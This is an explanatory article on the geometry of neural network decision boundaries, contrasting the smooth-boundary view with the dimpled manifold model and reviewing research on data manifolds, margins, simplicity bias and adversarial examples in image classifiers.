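# Smooth boundaries and boundaries that follow the data: the dispute over the geometry of neural network classifiers

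## Decision boundaries, data manifolds and adversarial examples

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into cats and dogs. If each input is a list of n numbers, it is a point in an n-dimensional space, and the classifier divides that space into regions with different labels. The surface where the regions meet is the decision boundary. Neural networks learn their boundaries from labelled examples, and researchers disagree about the shape that results. On the smooth-boundary view, a good boundary is a smooth, simple surface that passes roughly midway between groups of examples of different classes. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) proposed the data-following view, in which the boundary lies close to all the data and bends slightly around the examples. The disagreement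 matters mainly because a trained network can be right about nearly every ordinary photograph and still give a wrong answer after a change too small for a person to notice.

### The classifier and its boundary

The running example is CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Each picture is therefore a point in the cube [0,1]ⁿ with n = 3,072. Almost all points in this cube, however, are images that look like television static.

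With only two of the classes, cats and dogs, the network computes a single number f(x) from the picture x and answers "cat" if the number is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of points where f(x) = 0. One equation removes one degree of freedom, so the boundary ordinarily has dimension n − 1, here 3,071. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) shows that this holds with probability 1 when the network uses smooth activation functions (the simple nonlinear functions between its layers) and is trained by gradient descent from random starting weights. With ten classes, there is a piece of boundary between each pair of classes that meet. Two classes are enough for the argument, and Shamir and colleagues also use only two.

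The word "smooth" can mislead here. An informal explainer, *The Geometry of Adversarial Perturbations*, gives the example of 100 sin(100x), which is mathematically smooth but looks like a mess on any ordinary plot. A network's boundary can likewise be flat under enough magnification but badly crumpled at the larger scale that separates one photograph from another, which is the scale the dispute is about.

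The margin of a correctly classified image is its distance to the nearest point of the decision boundary. Distances are Euclidean unless stated otherwise. The shortest path meets the boundary at a right angle, and *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) uses this property to check whether an attack has found the nearest point.

### The data manifold

Photographs fill very little of the cube. Researchers usually assume that natural images lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension k, called the data manifold, much as a two-dimensional sheet of paper sits in a three-dimensional room. Pope, Zhu and colleagues repeat two standard reasons for this assumption in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021). Small changes to the brightness or contrast of any photograph produce other, very similar photographs, and pixels drawn at random hardly ever form a picture.

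Pope and colleagues also estimated k. In a k-dimensional set, the number of points within distance r of a given point grows roughly as r to the power k, so the dimension can be estimated from the distances between an image and its nearest neighbours. For CIFAR-10 this method gave between 13 and 26, depending on how many neighbours they counted. For ImageNet, whose larger photographs have 150,528 numbers each, it gave 26 to 43. As a check, they ran the method on artificial images from a generator with ten free inputs, where the dimension cannot exceed ten, and the estimates were close to ten.

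Estimates of k depend heavily on the method. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) reports values from about 16 to 34 for the bird and cat classes of CIFAR-10, depending on the estimator. It also cites newer estimators, built on diffusion models, that give 66 to 152 for single classes of handwritten digits, whereas the neighbour method gives about 14 for the whole collection. Those digit images have only 784 pixels, so at the top of that range k is nearly a fifth of n, which makes it harder to call the data "low-dimensional". Pope and colleagues also grant that one cannot be sure a dataset samples a manifold at all. The arguments that follow need only that k is much smaller than n, which seems safe for CIFAR-10.

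The difference n − k is the codimension. With k = 20, CIFAR-10 has a codimension of 3,052. Each photograph has k independent on-manifold directions, which run along the data manifold, and n − k off-manifold directions, which are perpendicular to it. A small on-manifold step leads to another plausible photograph, perhaps of the same cat in slightly stronger light. A small off-manifold step adds a pattern that no camera would have recorded. Any small change to a picture is the sum of an on-manifold and an off-manifold part.

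The labelled photographs used in training specify what sign f should have on the manifold. They give almost no information about f away from it, and nearly all directions lead off the manifold.

### Adversarial examples and the distance to the boundary

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported that for every sample they tried, they could find a barely perceptible change that made an image network misclassify it. They named the altered inputs "adversarial examples". In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (a 2013 conference paper, posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues independently discovered the weakness and used it to get malicious PDF files past trained detectors.

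An adversarial example is an input x + r in which the change r is too slight for a person to see a difference in class, yet the classifier changes its answer. For CIFAR-10, the most common limit on r lets each of the 3,072 numbers in a picture change by at most 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if every number changes by the full amount, the new picture is a Euclidean distance of only about 1.7 from the original, while two random points in the cube of possible pictures are typically more than 22 apart. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report that attacks within this limit reduced a standard network's accuracy on test pictures from 94.78% to 0%. Some training methods reduce this weakness, but Salvatore and colleagues judge even the best resulting networks to be far less robust than human vision.

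How far away is the boundary, then? A short calculation gives an estimate that the whole dispute relies on. Let an attacker move from x by a small step r. To first order,

f(x + r) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · r,

where the gradient ∇f(x) lists the rates at which f changes with each of the n inputs. The step reaches the boundary when the right-hand side is zero, that is, when ∇f(x) · r = −f(x). A step of length ‖r‖ can change f by at most ‖r‖ times ‖∇f(x)‖, and it achieves this only if it runs straight along the gradient or straight against it. The shortest step that reaches the boundary therefore has length

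distance ≈ |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖.

If f is linear, the boundary is flat and the formula is exact. For networks, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies the formula repeatedly, taking the step it gives and recomputing the gradient at the new point until the predicted class changes. On one CIFAR-10 network, the average change needed was 2.3% of the image's length as a vector. The one-step version is still used to measure margin with little compute, for instance in the training method that *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes.

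If f(x) is 5 and the gradient has length 10, the boundary is about 0.5 away. A move of that length, spread evenly over 3,072 numbers, changes each by 0.009, or roughly two of the 255 brightness levels of an ordinary image file. These changes are invisible, but because they all push f the same way, together they produce a wrong answer.

The estimated distance to the boundary depends only on the ratio of f to its gradient. Multiplying f by ten also multiplies the gradient by ten but doesn't move the boundary, so a gradient is large only relative to the size of f. Far from the boundary, a network's output often levels off and its gradient shrinks almost to zero. The formula then gives a very large distance, which may be badly wrong.

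Attacks give firmer information, because an adversarial example at distance d from the original picture proves that the boundary is no further away than d. A failed attack within that distance doesn't prove that the boundary is further away, since a better attack may succeed. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) recommends projected gradient descent (PGD) as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. PGD repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases the network's error, and moves the picture back within the allowed distance from the original whenever a step takes it too far.

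### Two pictures of the boundary

Shamir and colleagues illustrate their proposal in three dimensions. Take a cube and let a flat horizontal sheet float in it at half height, z = 0.5. The sheet is the data manifold, so k = 2 and n = 3. All the natural images lie on it, the cats in some patches and the dogs in others. Up and down are the off-manifold directions. (In the real case some three thousand directions take the place of this single vertical one, which the drawing cannot show.)

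On the smooth-boundary view, the boundary follows a curve on the sheet between the cat patches and the dog patches, and extends straight up and down through the cube as vertical walls. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) makes the idea of a boundary midway between classes exact by defining the decision axis, the set of points equally far from the two nearest classes. If the sheet is flat, the decision axis consists exactly of vertical walls, because moving up or down from the sheet adds the same amount to both squared distances. With such a boundary, an attacker who wants to get a cat picture classified as a dog has to move it sideways along the sheet until it is about halfway to being a dog.

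On the data-following view, the boundary is also a nearly horizontal sheet, almost touching the data. It passes just below the cats and just above the dogs, and crosses the data only in the gaps between them. The network labels points above the boundary "cat" and points below it "dog". An attacker can therefore change a cat's label to "dog" by moving it a tiny distance straight down, without going near the dogs, and the result still looks like a cat.

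A formula makes the comparison plain. Write (u, v) for the position on the sheet, and let s(u, v) be any function that is positive over the cats and negative over the dogs. Then

walls: f = s(u, v)

nearly horizontal sheet: f = z − 0.5 + ε s(u, v), with ε a small positive number.

On the data z is 0.5, so the second function reduces to ε s(u, v), which has the same sign as s(u, v) everywhere. The two classifiers therefore agree on every natural image, including those not yet taken, but differ in where the nearest boundary lies. For the walls, the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary is |s| / ‖∇s‖, measured sideways. For the nearly horizontal sheet, the gradient points almost straight up and has length close to 1, so the estimate is about ε|s|, and ε can be arbitrarily small without changing any answer on the data.

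So accuracy on ordinary test photographs cannot decide between the two views, however large the test set. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell observe that adversarial examples can exist even for a classifier that is perfect on the data manifold. A robust classifier must also be correct throughout a tube of some radius around the manifold, and this tube has the full dimension n even though the manifold has only dimension k. Deciding between the views therefore requires evidence from off the manifold, or an argument about which boundary training is likely to produce.

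### What is in dispute

One argument that decision boundaries cross the data manifold like walls starts from limited complexity. A network has finitely many adjustable weights and cannot produce an arbitrarily intricate surface, so, the argument goes, it has to settle for a smooth, simple one between the classes. Shamir and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same limit. They argue that if many clusters of both classes are scattered over the manifold, a wall has to wind between them, and the side on which it passes one cluster restricts how it can pass others. A boundary that runs along the manifold can dip under one cluster and rise over the next without this conflict.

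A boundary that follows the data may not be more complex than one that doesn't. The sheet in the cube is almost flat, whereas the walls may have to turn sharply. This differs from what the phrase "follows the data" suggests, which is a surface with a kink for each memorised example. Which boundary is more complex depends largely on how one defines complexity.

The discussion began with the observation that trained networks are fragile. A smooth boundary at a good distance from both classes would make a network robust, so the smooth-boundary view alone does not explain this fragility. A common suggestion is that real boundaries depart from the ideal by having spikes that reach close to the data. The Lamarr Institute's *Robust or vulnerable*, an account of research on boundary shape for general readers, draws this contrast but also reports that robust networks have locally sharp boundaries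 too. The data-following view can explain fragility without spikes, since it places every image right beside the boundary. However, it requires an explanation of why training would put the boundary there, and measurements showing that it does.

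## The argument that limited complexity makes a good boundary smooth and simple

The argument for walls runs roughly as follows.

1. A network has finitely many weights, so it can produce only boundaries of limited complexity.
2. Training tries to put each example on the correct side of the boundary and as far from it as possible.
3. So the best boundary is a smooth surface that runs between the groups of examples.

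This argument appears more often in pictures than in words. Shamir and colleagues reconstruct it from a sketch, used in many papers and talks, in which a curved line separates red clusters from blue ones. They consider the sketch "highly misleading".

For a linear classifier, though, the argument is close to a theorem. The boundary is always flat, and if some flat boundary separates the two classes, gradient descent on the usual loss turns it towards the position with the widest gap to the nearest examples. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, recount this result before extending part of it to deeper networks. The argument is harder to make for classifiers whose boundaries can bend.

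### Limited complexity as an argument for the sheet

Shamir and colleagues reversed the argument in the first version of their paper, dated June 2021, claiming that a boundary along the manifold avoids the conflicts that arise when a boundary cuts through it. They argued that with many randomly placed clusters, a boundary "of bounded complexity" that cuts through the manifold has many possible positions, all about equally bad. The revised version omits this passage and argues instead that the boundary can bend more gently around the examples if the network's output changes steeply in the off-manifold directions.

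The reversal has its own weakness, because limited complexity favours the sheet only if complexity means the bending of the surface. Any classifier that gets the training data right has to switch class somewhere between each cat cluster and each neighbouring dog cluster. On an 8 × 8 chessboard of clusters there are 112 such borders, and the sheet must cross the data at all of them, just where the walls would stand. The sheet bends less than the walls as a surface in the cube, but the function s that determines where it dips and rises has to do the same sorting as before. A network with too few weights to represent s can build neither boundary.

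### What a network can fit

The claim about finitely many weights is literally true. Universal approximation theorems, which go back to Cybenko in 1989, show that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on the cube as closely as desired, but only if there is no limit on the layer's size. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) points out that deep networks whose layers are all narrow may lack even this property. These theorems therefore do not refute the premise, but the argument also needs the limit to be tight enough, in networks of ordinary size, to stop the boundary from bending around individual examples.

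In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this directly by replacing the label of every CIFAR-10 training picture with a random class. This left no pattern to learn, so a network could fit the labels only by learning each picture individually. An image network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures and 9.78% on test pictures, about chance for ten classes. The training settings were the same as for the true labels, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. Networks also fitted pictures of pure noise.

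They also proved that a two-layer network with 2m + n weights can give any labels to m examples in n dimensions. For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, that is 103,072 weights, a sixteenth as many as the image network had. Such a network can project all the pictures onto a line and give each picture one neuron, which switches on just before the picture's position and corrects the output to the required value.

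The resulting boundary is a stack of parallel flat sheets, with at least one sheet between any two neighbouring pictures on the line that have different labels. The longest diagonal of the cube is about 55, so 50,000 pictures on the line are on average at most 0.0011 apart. The boundary as a whole is not simple, even though each sheet is flat.

In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain why the experiments with random labels also rule out the idea that training reaches only a subset of the network's possible functions that is simple in the sense of classical learning theory. If the subset were simple in that sense, training error and test error would have to stay close together. Test error is necessarily high with random labels, so training error would be high too, but it was almost zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise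 concludes that bounds based on a network's architecture alone are usually too weak to be informative.

### What training prefers

Networks can produce very intricate boundaries, but the premise could be weakened to the claim that training rarely picks one when a simpler boundary fits. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, an essay on why networks generalise, supports this claim by comparing a polynomial with a network. A polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points will probably be useless between the points. A network with 500,000 weights, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, does well on new digits, and adding weights usually improves it. Both could fit their data in many ways, so the difference must lie in which fit each method selects. The networks' tendency towards simpler fits is usually called simplicity bias.

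Part of this bias is present before training begins. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes the common architectures and starting weights as sharply skewed towards simple functions. Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, shows how this can happen without a clever training method. His example is a target rule that sorts black-and-white images of n pixels into two classes. A rule picked uniformly at random from all those that fit the sample almost always does no better than chance on new images. Berchenko's alternative is to build random formulas out of AND and OR and keep the first one that fits.

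- A random formula computes the target rule with probability at least of the order of (1/8n)ᴸ, where L is the size of the smallest formula for it.
- A rule that is no better than chance fits s sample images by luck with probability of about (1/2)ˢ.

If L is small enough compared with s, the search will find a good rule long before it finds a bad one by chance. Berchenko estimates that with a million images of 784 pixels, the method still works even if the target needs about 350,000 gates. The search favours simple rules because there are many more ways to build them. Berchenko concludes that the optimiser affects training but is not the main cause of the bias towards simple rules.

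Networks also tend to learn simple behaviour before complex behaviour. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviews experiments in which a linear classifier could account for most of what a network had learned early in training, with more complex behaviour appearing later. Spectral bias is a version of the same finding in terms of frequency, in which networks fit the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones. In very wide networks, this happens because training behaves like linear regression on a fixed set of patterns. The error in each pattern shrinks as exp(−λt), where t is training time and λ is the pattern's rate. Slowly varying patterns have larger rates, so networks learn them first. A pattern whose rate is a hundred times smaller takes a hundred times as long to learn.

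Recent work mostly refines this argument. Larger networks often show more simplicity bias despite their greater expressive power, according to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025). In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as compression, which favors a more complex function only if it shortens the description of the labels enough to offset its own longer description. They predict that networks move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the amount of data grows, and networks on a partly synthetic benchmark did so. The bias does not always help. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) measures it by frequency and distinguishes its role in different kinds of image task. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work in which transformers,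 the architecture behind language models, had such a strong simplicity bias that they failed to learn from some specially constructed noisy datasets.

Sterkenburg and colleagues report an explanation of how a network with such a bias can still fit a mislabelled picture. Other researchers derived it for linear models and simplified two-layer networks, where the fitted function is the sum of a simple part, which does the predicting, and a spiky part, which fits the awkward examples and hardly affects predictions on other inputs.

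Measurements on real networks fit this argument reasonably well. Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023), in *The Missing Margin*, gave wrong labels to 20% of a set of handwritten digits and 10% of CIFAR-10, then trained networks until they fitted nearly all the examples. They then searched for the boundary point nearest each of 10,000 training examples. The mislabelled examples had significantly smaller margins than the correctly labelled ones. Theunissen and colleagues suggest that this is because a mislabelled example sits among correctly labelled examples of its true class, so the boundary has to pass between them.

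Classical theory has theorems that connect a small class of functions to good predictions, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function. In their view, researchers call a property such as smoothness or small weights "simplicity", and the name makes preferring it seem obviously right. The preference for simplicity is well documented, but it does not imply that the preferred boundary is smooth or that it runs midway between the classes.

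### Distance from the boundary and the margin that training increases

The claim that training pushes the boundary away from the examples mixes up two quantities. One is the margin in input space, which is about |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖. The other is the quantity that gradient descent tends to increase. Lyu and Li call it the normalised margin:

normalised margin = minᵢ yᵢ f(xᵢ) / ‖θ‖ᴸ.

Here yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the class of example i, θ is the list of all the weights, and L is now the number of layers. Lyu and Li proved that once a network fits all its training examples, a smoothed version of this quantity never decreases, and the weights approach a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum. The proof covers networks whose output scales as a fixed power of their weights, such as those with ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero) and no constant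 terms.

The two formulas have much the same numerator but different denominators. In a linear classifier, the gradient with respect to the input is the weight vector, so the denominators are also the same and the argument works. In a deeper network, the size of the weights only limits how large the gradient can be. The normalised margin, divided by a Lipschitz constant, therefore gives a minimum distance to the boundary, but doesn't show that the boundary is far away.

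*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that the two can even conflict. A simple case with 1,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions shows how. The examples are all at right angles to one another and have length √3,072, or about 55. One two-layer network gives each example its own neuron, which outputs zero for all the others. Another adds up the examples, each with a plus or minus sign for its class, and uses the sum as a single shared direction. Both networks correctly output +1 or −1 on every example.

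| | One neuron per example | One shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible sum of squared weights | about 2,000 | about 2.3 |
| Normalised margin | 0.0005 | 0.44 |
| Distance from each example to the boundary | more than 13.8 | 1.75 |

The shared direction is almost 900 times better by the normalised margin, even though its boundary is about eight times closer to every example. Sharing needs less weight, but a small step along the shared direction adds up contributions from all 1,000 examples at once.

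Vardi and colleagues show that gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) produces fragility of this order in two-layer networks of any width, although robust networks exist for the same data. A single perturbation, with its sign flipped for one of the classes, makes the network misclassify every example. The theorem assumes that the examples are nearly perpendicular and that there are fewer examples than dimensions. In their experiments, the same perturbation also changed almost all the labels in much larger datasets.

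Even where the two margins agree, training may take too long to get there. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) studied a network with two neurons trained on two examples, at −1 and +1 on a line, which is about the smallest case possible. Gradient descent does move the boundary to the midpoint, but for almost every starting point the remaining gap shrinks only like 1/ln(t) after t steps. Halving the gap therefore requires squaring the number of steps. For example, halving the gap left after a thousand steps takes a million steps, and halving it again takes a trillion.

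These results do not show that training always leads to fragile networks. Smorodinsky and colleagues cite a proof that shallow networks with a modified activation function become robust when the data form clusters, and Lyu and Li observed that longer training noticeably increased input distances in their experiments. The choice of optimiser also matters because, according to *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026), different optimisers maximise margins relative to different norms in linear models.

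Measurements during training go against the premise more directly. Mickisch and colleagues used DeepFool to estimate the average distance to the boundary after each pass through the data, on CIFAR-10 and two simpler image datasets. The distance jumped after the first pass, then declined and never returned to that peak, even while test accuracy was still improving. It was about the same for training and test images. DeepFool gives upper estimates, so the true distances may be smaller.

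Mickisch and colleagues considered whether the networks lacked the capacity to keep the boundary further from the data. They found evidence against this, since adversarial training of the same architectures kept the average distance fairly high. Theunissen and colleagues found that input margins grow with the size of the network. The two findings are compatible, because Theunissen and colleagues compared trained networks of different sizes, while Mickisch and colleagues followed each network through its training.

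*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) also notes that recent results suggest networks maximise the margin in their raw output values, yet their boundaries lie "alarmingly close" to any input. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024), a thesis, notes that earlier research had established no strong link between good accuracy and a wide input margin.

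The simplest boundary can also lie closer to the data than a more complex one. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* describes an experiment in which either of two coordinates could separate the classes. One coordinate needed only a single cut, while the other arranged the classes in three alternating slabs and so needed two. The networks learned the single cut even when it left the smaller margin. Where no boundary is both the simplest and the most distant, training seems to favour the simplest.

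### From simple to smooth

Even if training does prefer simple functions, which boundary it favors depends on how complexity is measured. If the walls and the nearly horizontal sheet in the cube are scaled to give equal outputs on the data, the walls are f = s and the sheet is f = s + (z − 0.5)/ε. The extra term is linear, and only a constant has a lower frequency, so a preference for low frequencies gives no reason to choose the walls. A preference for small weights might, since a steep slope needs large weights. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) treats the question of what "simple" means for a network as a fundamental obstacle.

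Smoothness is also different from simplicity. The functions sin(αx) are all smooth, and each has only one adjustable number, α, but Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the family has infinite capacity. For any number of suitably placed points and any choice of labels, some value of α produces those labels. A square is a simple region, but its border has four sharp corners.

The most awkward case for the smooth-boundary view is one where the true border is nowhere smooth. The equation z³ = 1 has three solutions in the complex plane. Newton's method looks for one of them by starting from a guess z and repeatedly replacing it with

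z − (z³ − 1) / (3z²).

Almost every starting point leads to one of the three solutions. Colouring each point by the solution it reaches gives a classification problem with three classes and no noise. The rule fits on one line, but the border between the colours is a fractal. It never straightens out under magnification, and every point on it touches all three colours. A broad region of a single colour surrounds each solution. Someone who sampled only from those regions would see three well-separated clusters and probably draw smooth curves between them.

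This refutes the general claim that the best boundary must be smooth. It is less clear how much this matters for photographs. The example gives no reason to think that cats and dogs divide in this way, and few natural pictures lie near the border between them. A smooth approximation would also misclassify pictures only in a band around the true border, although with a fractal border the area of that band shrinks slowly as the approximation improves. The objection doesn't help the data-following view either, because the sheet has to cross the data along the same border as the walls.

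The part of the argument that survives concerns the line where the boundary crosses the data manifold. Where examples of one class lie together and have consistent labels, that line is likely to be fairly simple, with tight detours around odd or mislabelled examples. The networks have capacity to spare, so this simplicity comes from a bias in training. The argument doesn't settle whether the boundary rises steeply from the manifold at that line or lies almost flat along the data, which depends on how f changes in the off-manifold directions.

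## The dimpled manifold model: a boundary that follows the data

Shamir and colleagues claim that the boundary lies close to the data manifold and that the gradient of f there is large and roughly perpendicular to the manifold. They also claim that training uses this steep slope.

### How training would shape the boundary

In the earlier cube example, the data lie on the horizontal sheet z = 0.5, and the classifier answers "cat" for every point above the boundary. Training goes roughly as follows.

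1. The starting weights are random, so the boundary starts out as a surface with a random orientation. It passes above the data in some places and below it in others.
2. Where the boundary is above the data, the network answers "dog" for every picture. The dogs there are already right and need hardly any correction, so the corrections come from the cats and push the boundary down. Where the boundary is below the data, the corrections come from the dogs and push it up. It therefore approaches the data from both sides until the two nearly coincide. Shamir and colleagues call this clinging.
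3. From then on, cats and dogs pull the boundary in opposite directions. It settles slightly below each cat and slightly above each dog, and these small displacements are the dimples.

Shamir and colleagues compare the boundary to a thin metal sheet that many light hammer blows bend into shape.

The dimples can stay shallow because f has a steep slope. Suppose the network must output +5 at a cat and −5 at a dog close by. If f rises by 10 per unit of height, the boundary has to pass 0.5 below the cat and 0.5 above the dog, and these distances add up to the full height of the cube. If f rises by 1,000 per unit, 0.005 is enough on each side and the boundary hardly bends. Shamir and colleagues suggest that networks can have such steep slopes because each neuron adds up tiny contributions from a huge number of inputs. The steep slope also means that an attacker needs to move a picture by only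 0.005 to reach the boundary.

### Evidence for two phases

Shamir and colleagues first tested this in two and three dimensions, where the boundary can be drawn. They placed points of two classes on the line y = 0.5 in a square, and on the plane z = 0.5 in a cube. They then trained a two-layer network with 4,000 hidden neurons for 200 passes through the data. In snapshots taken during training, the boundary first settled along the data and then bent around the points. At the end of training, the gradient at each point was almost perpendicular to the line or plane.

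Nobody can draw the boundary for real photographs, so for CIFAR-10 Shamir and colleagues tracked the average distance from the test pictures to the boundary of a ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image network. The distance fell rapidly in the first few training passes, then fluctuated without falling further. They interpret the fall as the boundary clinging to the data and the fluctuation as dimples growing in various directions.

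This curve is weak evidence for the mechanism, because an average distance reveals little about the boundary's shape. The distance could fall in the same way if a wall moved closer to one class or a boundary grew spikes. In the networks that Mickisch and colleagues tracked, the decline also began from a peak that training had produced, not from a random start far from the data.

Shamir and colleagues also concede that in high dimensions the boundary is already quite close to the images before training. A rough calculation shows why. Take a random two-layer network with standard starting weights and an input of n numbers, each about 1 in size. The output and its gradient are both about 1 in size, so the boundary is about 1 away from the input. The input's length is much larger, at about √n, or 55 for n = 3,072. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Daniely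 and Shacham proved a result of this kind for random networks whose layers shrink quickly in width, and others have since removed that restriction. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) makes the corresponding claim for convolutional networks, the usual kind for images.

In the square and the cube, the boundary starts far from the data, and clinging explains why it ends up nearby. In 3,072 dimensions the boundary already starts nearby, so clinging explains much less. The remaining question is why training doesn't push the boundary away.

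### Where the steep slope comes from

A later theorem gives an answer for a simple case. It appears in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* by Melamed, who also co-wrote the dimpled manifold paper, Yehudai and Vardi (2023). They studied data that lie exactly on a flat subspace through the origin, and trained only the first layer of a two-layer network. Each correction to a neuron's weights is a multiple of some training input, and no training input has an off-manifold part, so the off-manifold part of the weights never changes from its random starting value.

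In the notation used so far, Melamed and colleagues prove that with high probability

off-manifold slope ≥ √( a(n − k) / 2n ),

where a is the fraction of neurons that are active for the given picture. With half the neurons active, n = 3,072 and k = 20, the slope is at least about 0.5. The output at the examples nearest the boundary stays fairly small, because training all but stops once the network is confident. A modest slope is then enough to bring the boundary close, compared with the length of the input.

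Melamed and colleagues also prove that a single off-manifold direction, with its sign chosen according to the class, can change the label of any point on the subspace. The proof works only when the codimension is much larger than the number of neurons. For a codimension of 3,052, it covers only networks with about eight hidden neurons, though they regard this as a limitation of their technique. Their bound on the slope does not have this restriction.

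The theorem supports the claim that the boundary lies close to the data, but it weakens the explanation of how the boundary got there. In this setting, the steep slope is left over from the random initialization and training only fits the labels with that slope already in place, so training can't develop the slope to keep the dimples shallow.

In the line and plane experiments, the points sit at height 0.5 instead of 0, so the weights for height do change, but only as constant terms would. Because every example has height 0.5, each correction moves a neuron's height weight exactly half as far as its constant term.

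If the slope is left over from the starting weights, making those weights smaller should remove it. Melamed and colleagues tested this on 7 points along a line and 25 points on a plane. With default settings, a small step perpendicular to the data crossed the boundary. When they shrank the starting weights, or added a penalty on large weights, the boundary moved much further from the data in that direction. In one version of the plane experiment, it ended up almost perpendicular to the data, as in the smooth-boundary view. They also trained a three-layer network on handwritten digits projected onto 32 dimensions. Smaller starting weights made off-manifold attacks harder and left on-manifold attacks almost unchanged.

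So the same kind of network, trained on the same points, can produce either boundary. This makes it harder to claim that training by itself favors the sheet. How far the result extends to photographs is uncertain, because they don't lie exactly on a flat subspace. Melamed and colleagues report that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10 and 216 for 95%. The remaining directions still have some variance, so their weights do get some training.

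### What the model explains

Whatever causes the slope, a boundary that stays close to the data would explain several facts about adversarial examples, the most basic being how close they are to ordinary pictures. Shamir and colleagues ask how a network can classify cats and guacamole correctly if every cat has a "guacamole" image right beside it. In their model, the two classes aren't intertwined, because the region just below the real cats is "pseudo-guacamole", which the network labels guacamole but which contains no photographs of guacamole and no training images.

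The model also explains why the distance to the boundary is so similar from one cat image to the next, since the boundary runs roughly parallel to the whole cluster. If the boundary were a wall, a cat image near the edge of its cluster should be much easier to attack than one in the middle. The distances can only be approximately uniform, however, because Theunissen and colleagues found clearly smaller margins for mislabelled examples.

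Perturbations usually look like noise and do not resemble the class that the network reports. This is expected on the data-following view, because the attack moves perpendicular to the direction in which real examples of that class lie. Shamir and colleagues explain in an appendix that part of the effect also comes from the type of attack. Attacks that limit the change to each pixel usually change every pixel by the full amount, even background pixels that hardly matter, so the result looks like static. Attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation concentrate on the pixels that matter most, which produces a pattern that follows the outline of the object.

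The model also offers an explanation of how adversarial training can work. In the cube, attacks move cats down and dogs up, so the gap between the clusters stays open, leaving room for a new boundary when the attacked pictures are added to the training set. If attacks moved cats and dogs towards each other until they met in the middle, adding those pictures would leave no such gap.

Shamir and colleagues say adversarial training deepens the dimples. If the boundary is ε below a cat, the attack moves the cat about 2ε down, far enough for a confident wrong answer. Training on this picture with the label "cat" forces the dimple to go about 2ε deeper. Deeper dimples are harder to form and require sharper turns between neighbouring cats and dogs, where the boundary may miss a small cluster. This would explain why robust networks are harder to train and usually less accurate on ordinary pictures.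 It may also explain why attacks on robust networks often produce changes that a person can recognise, because once the off-manifold slope is gentler, the on-manifold part makes up a larger share of the gradient.

These explanations are qualitative, and the model doesn't predict how deep a dimple should be, how much accuracy should be lost or how many passes clinging should take. Shamir and colleagues also treat the claim that the boundary is close to the data as equivalent to the known fact that nearly every picture has an adversarial example nearby, so that fact can't count as independent confirmation. The direction of the perturbations is a more useful test, and the researchers measured it on three image datasets.

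Most of the facts above follow from a steep off-manifold slope alone, so any theory that predicts such a slope will explain them about as well. Yannic Kilcher (2021), who explains machine learning papers on YouTube, disagreed with the dimpled manifold model in a video soon after it appeared. He published code for his own replication and discussed an alternative called the "stretchy feature model".

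### Learning from wrong labels

The most surprising result that the model is meant to explain comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the normal way, then attacked it on every training picture. Each class had a fixed wrong class as its target, so that, for example, all birds became "cats" and all cats became "deer". They then labelled each picture with its new class. To a person, the result looks like a set of ordinary pictures with every label wrong.

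They then trained a new network from scratch on this set alone, in which no picture that looks like a cat had the label "cat". The network scored 43.7% on normal test pictures with their correct labels, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training.

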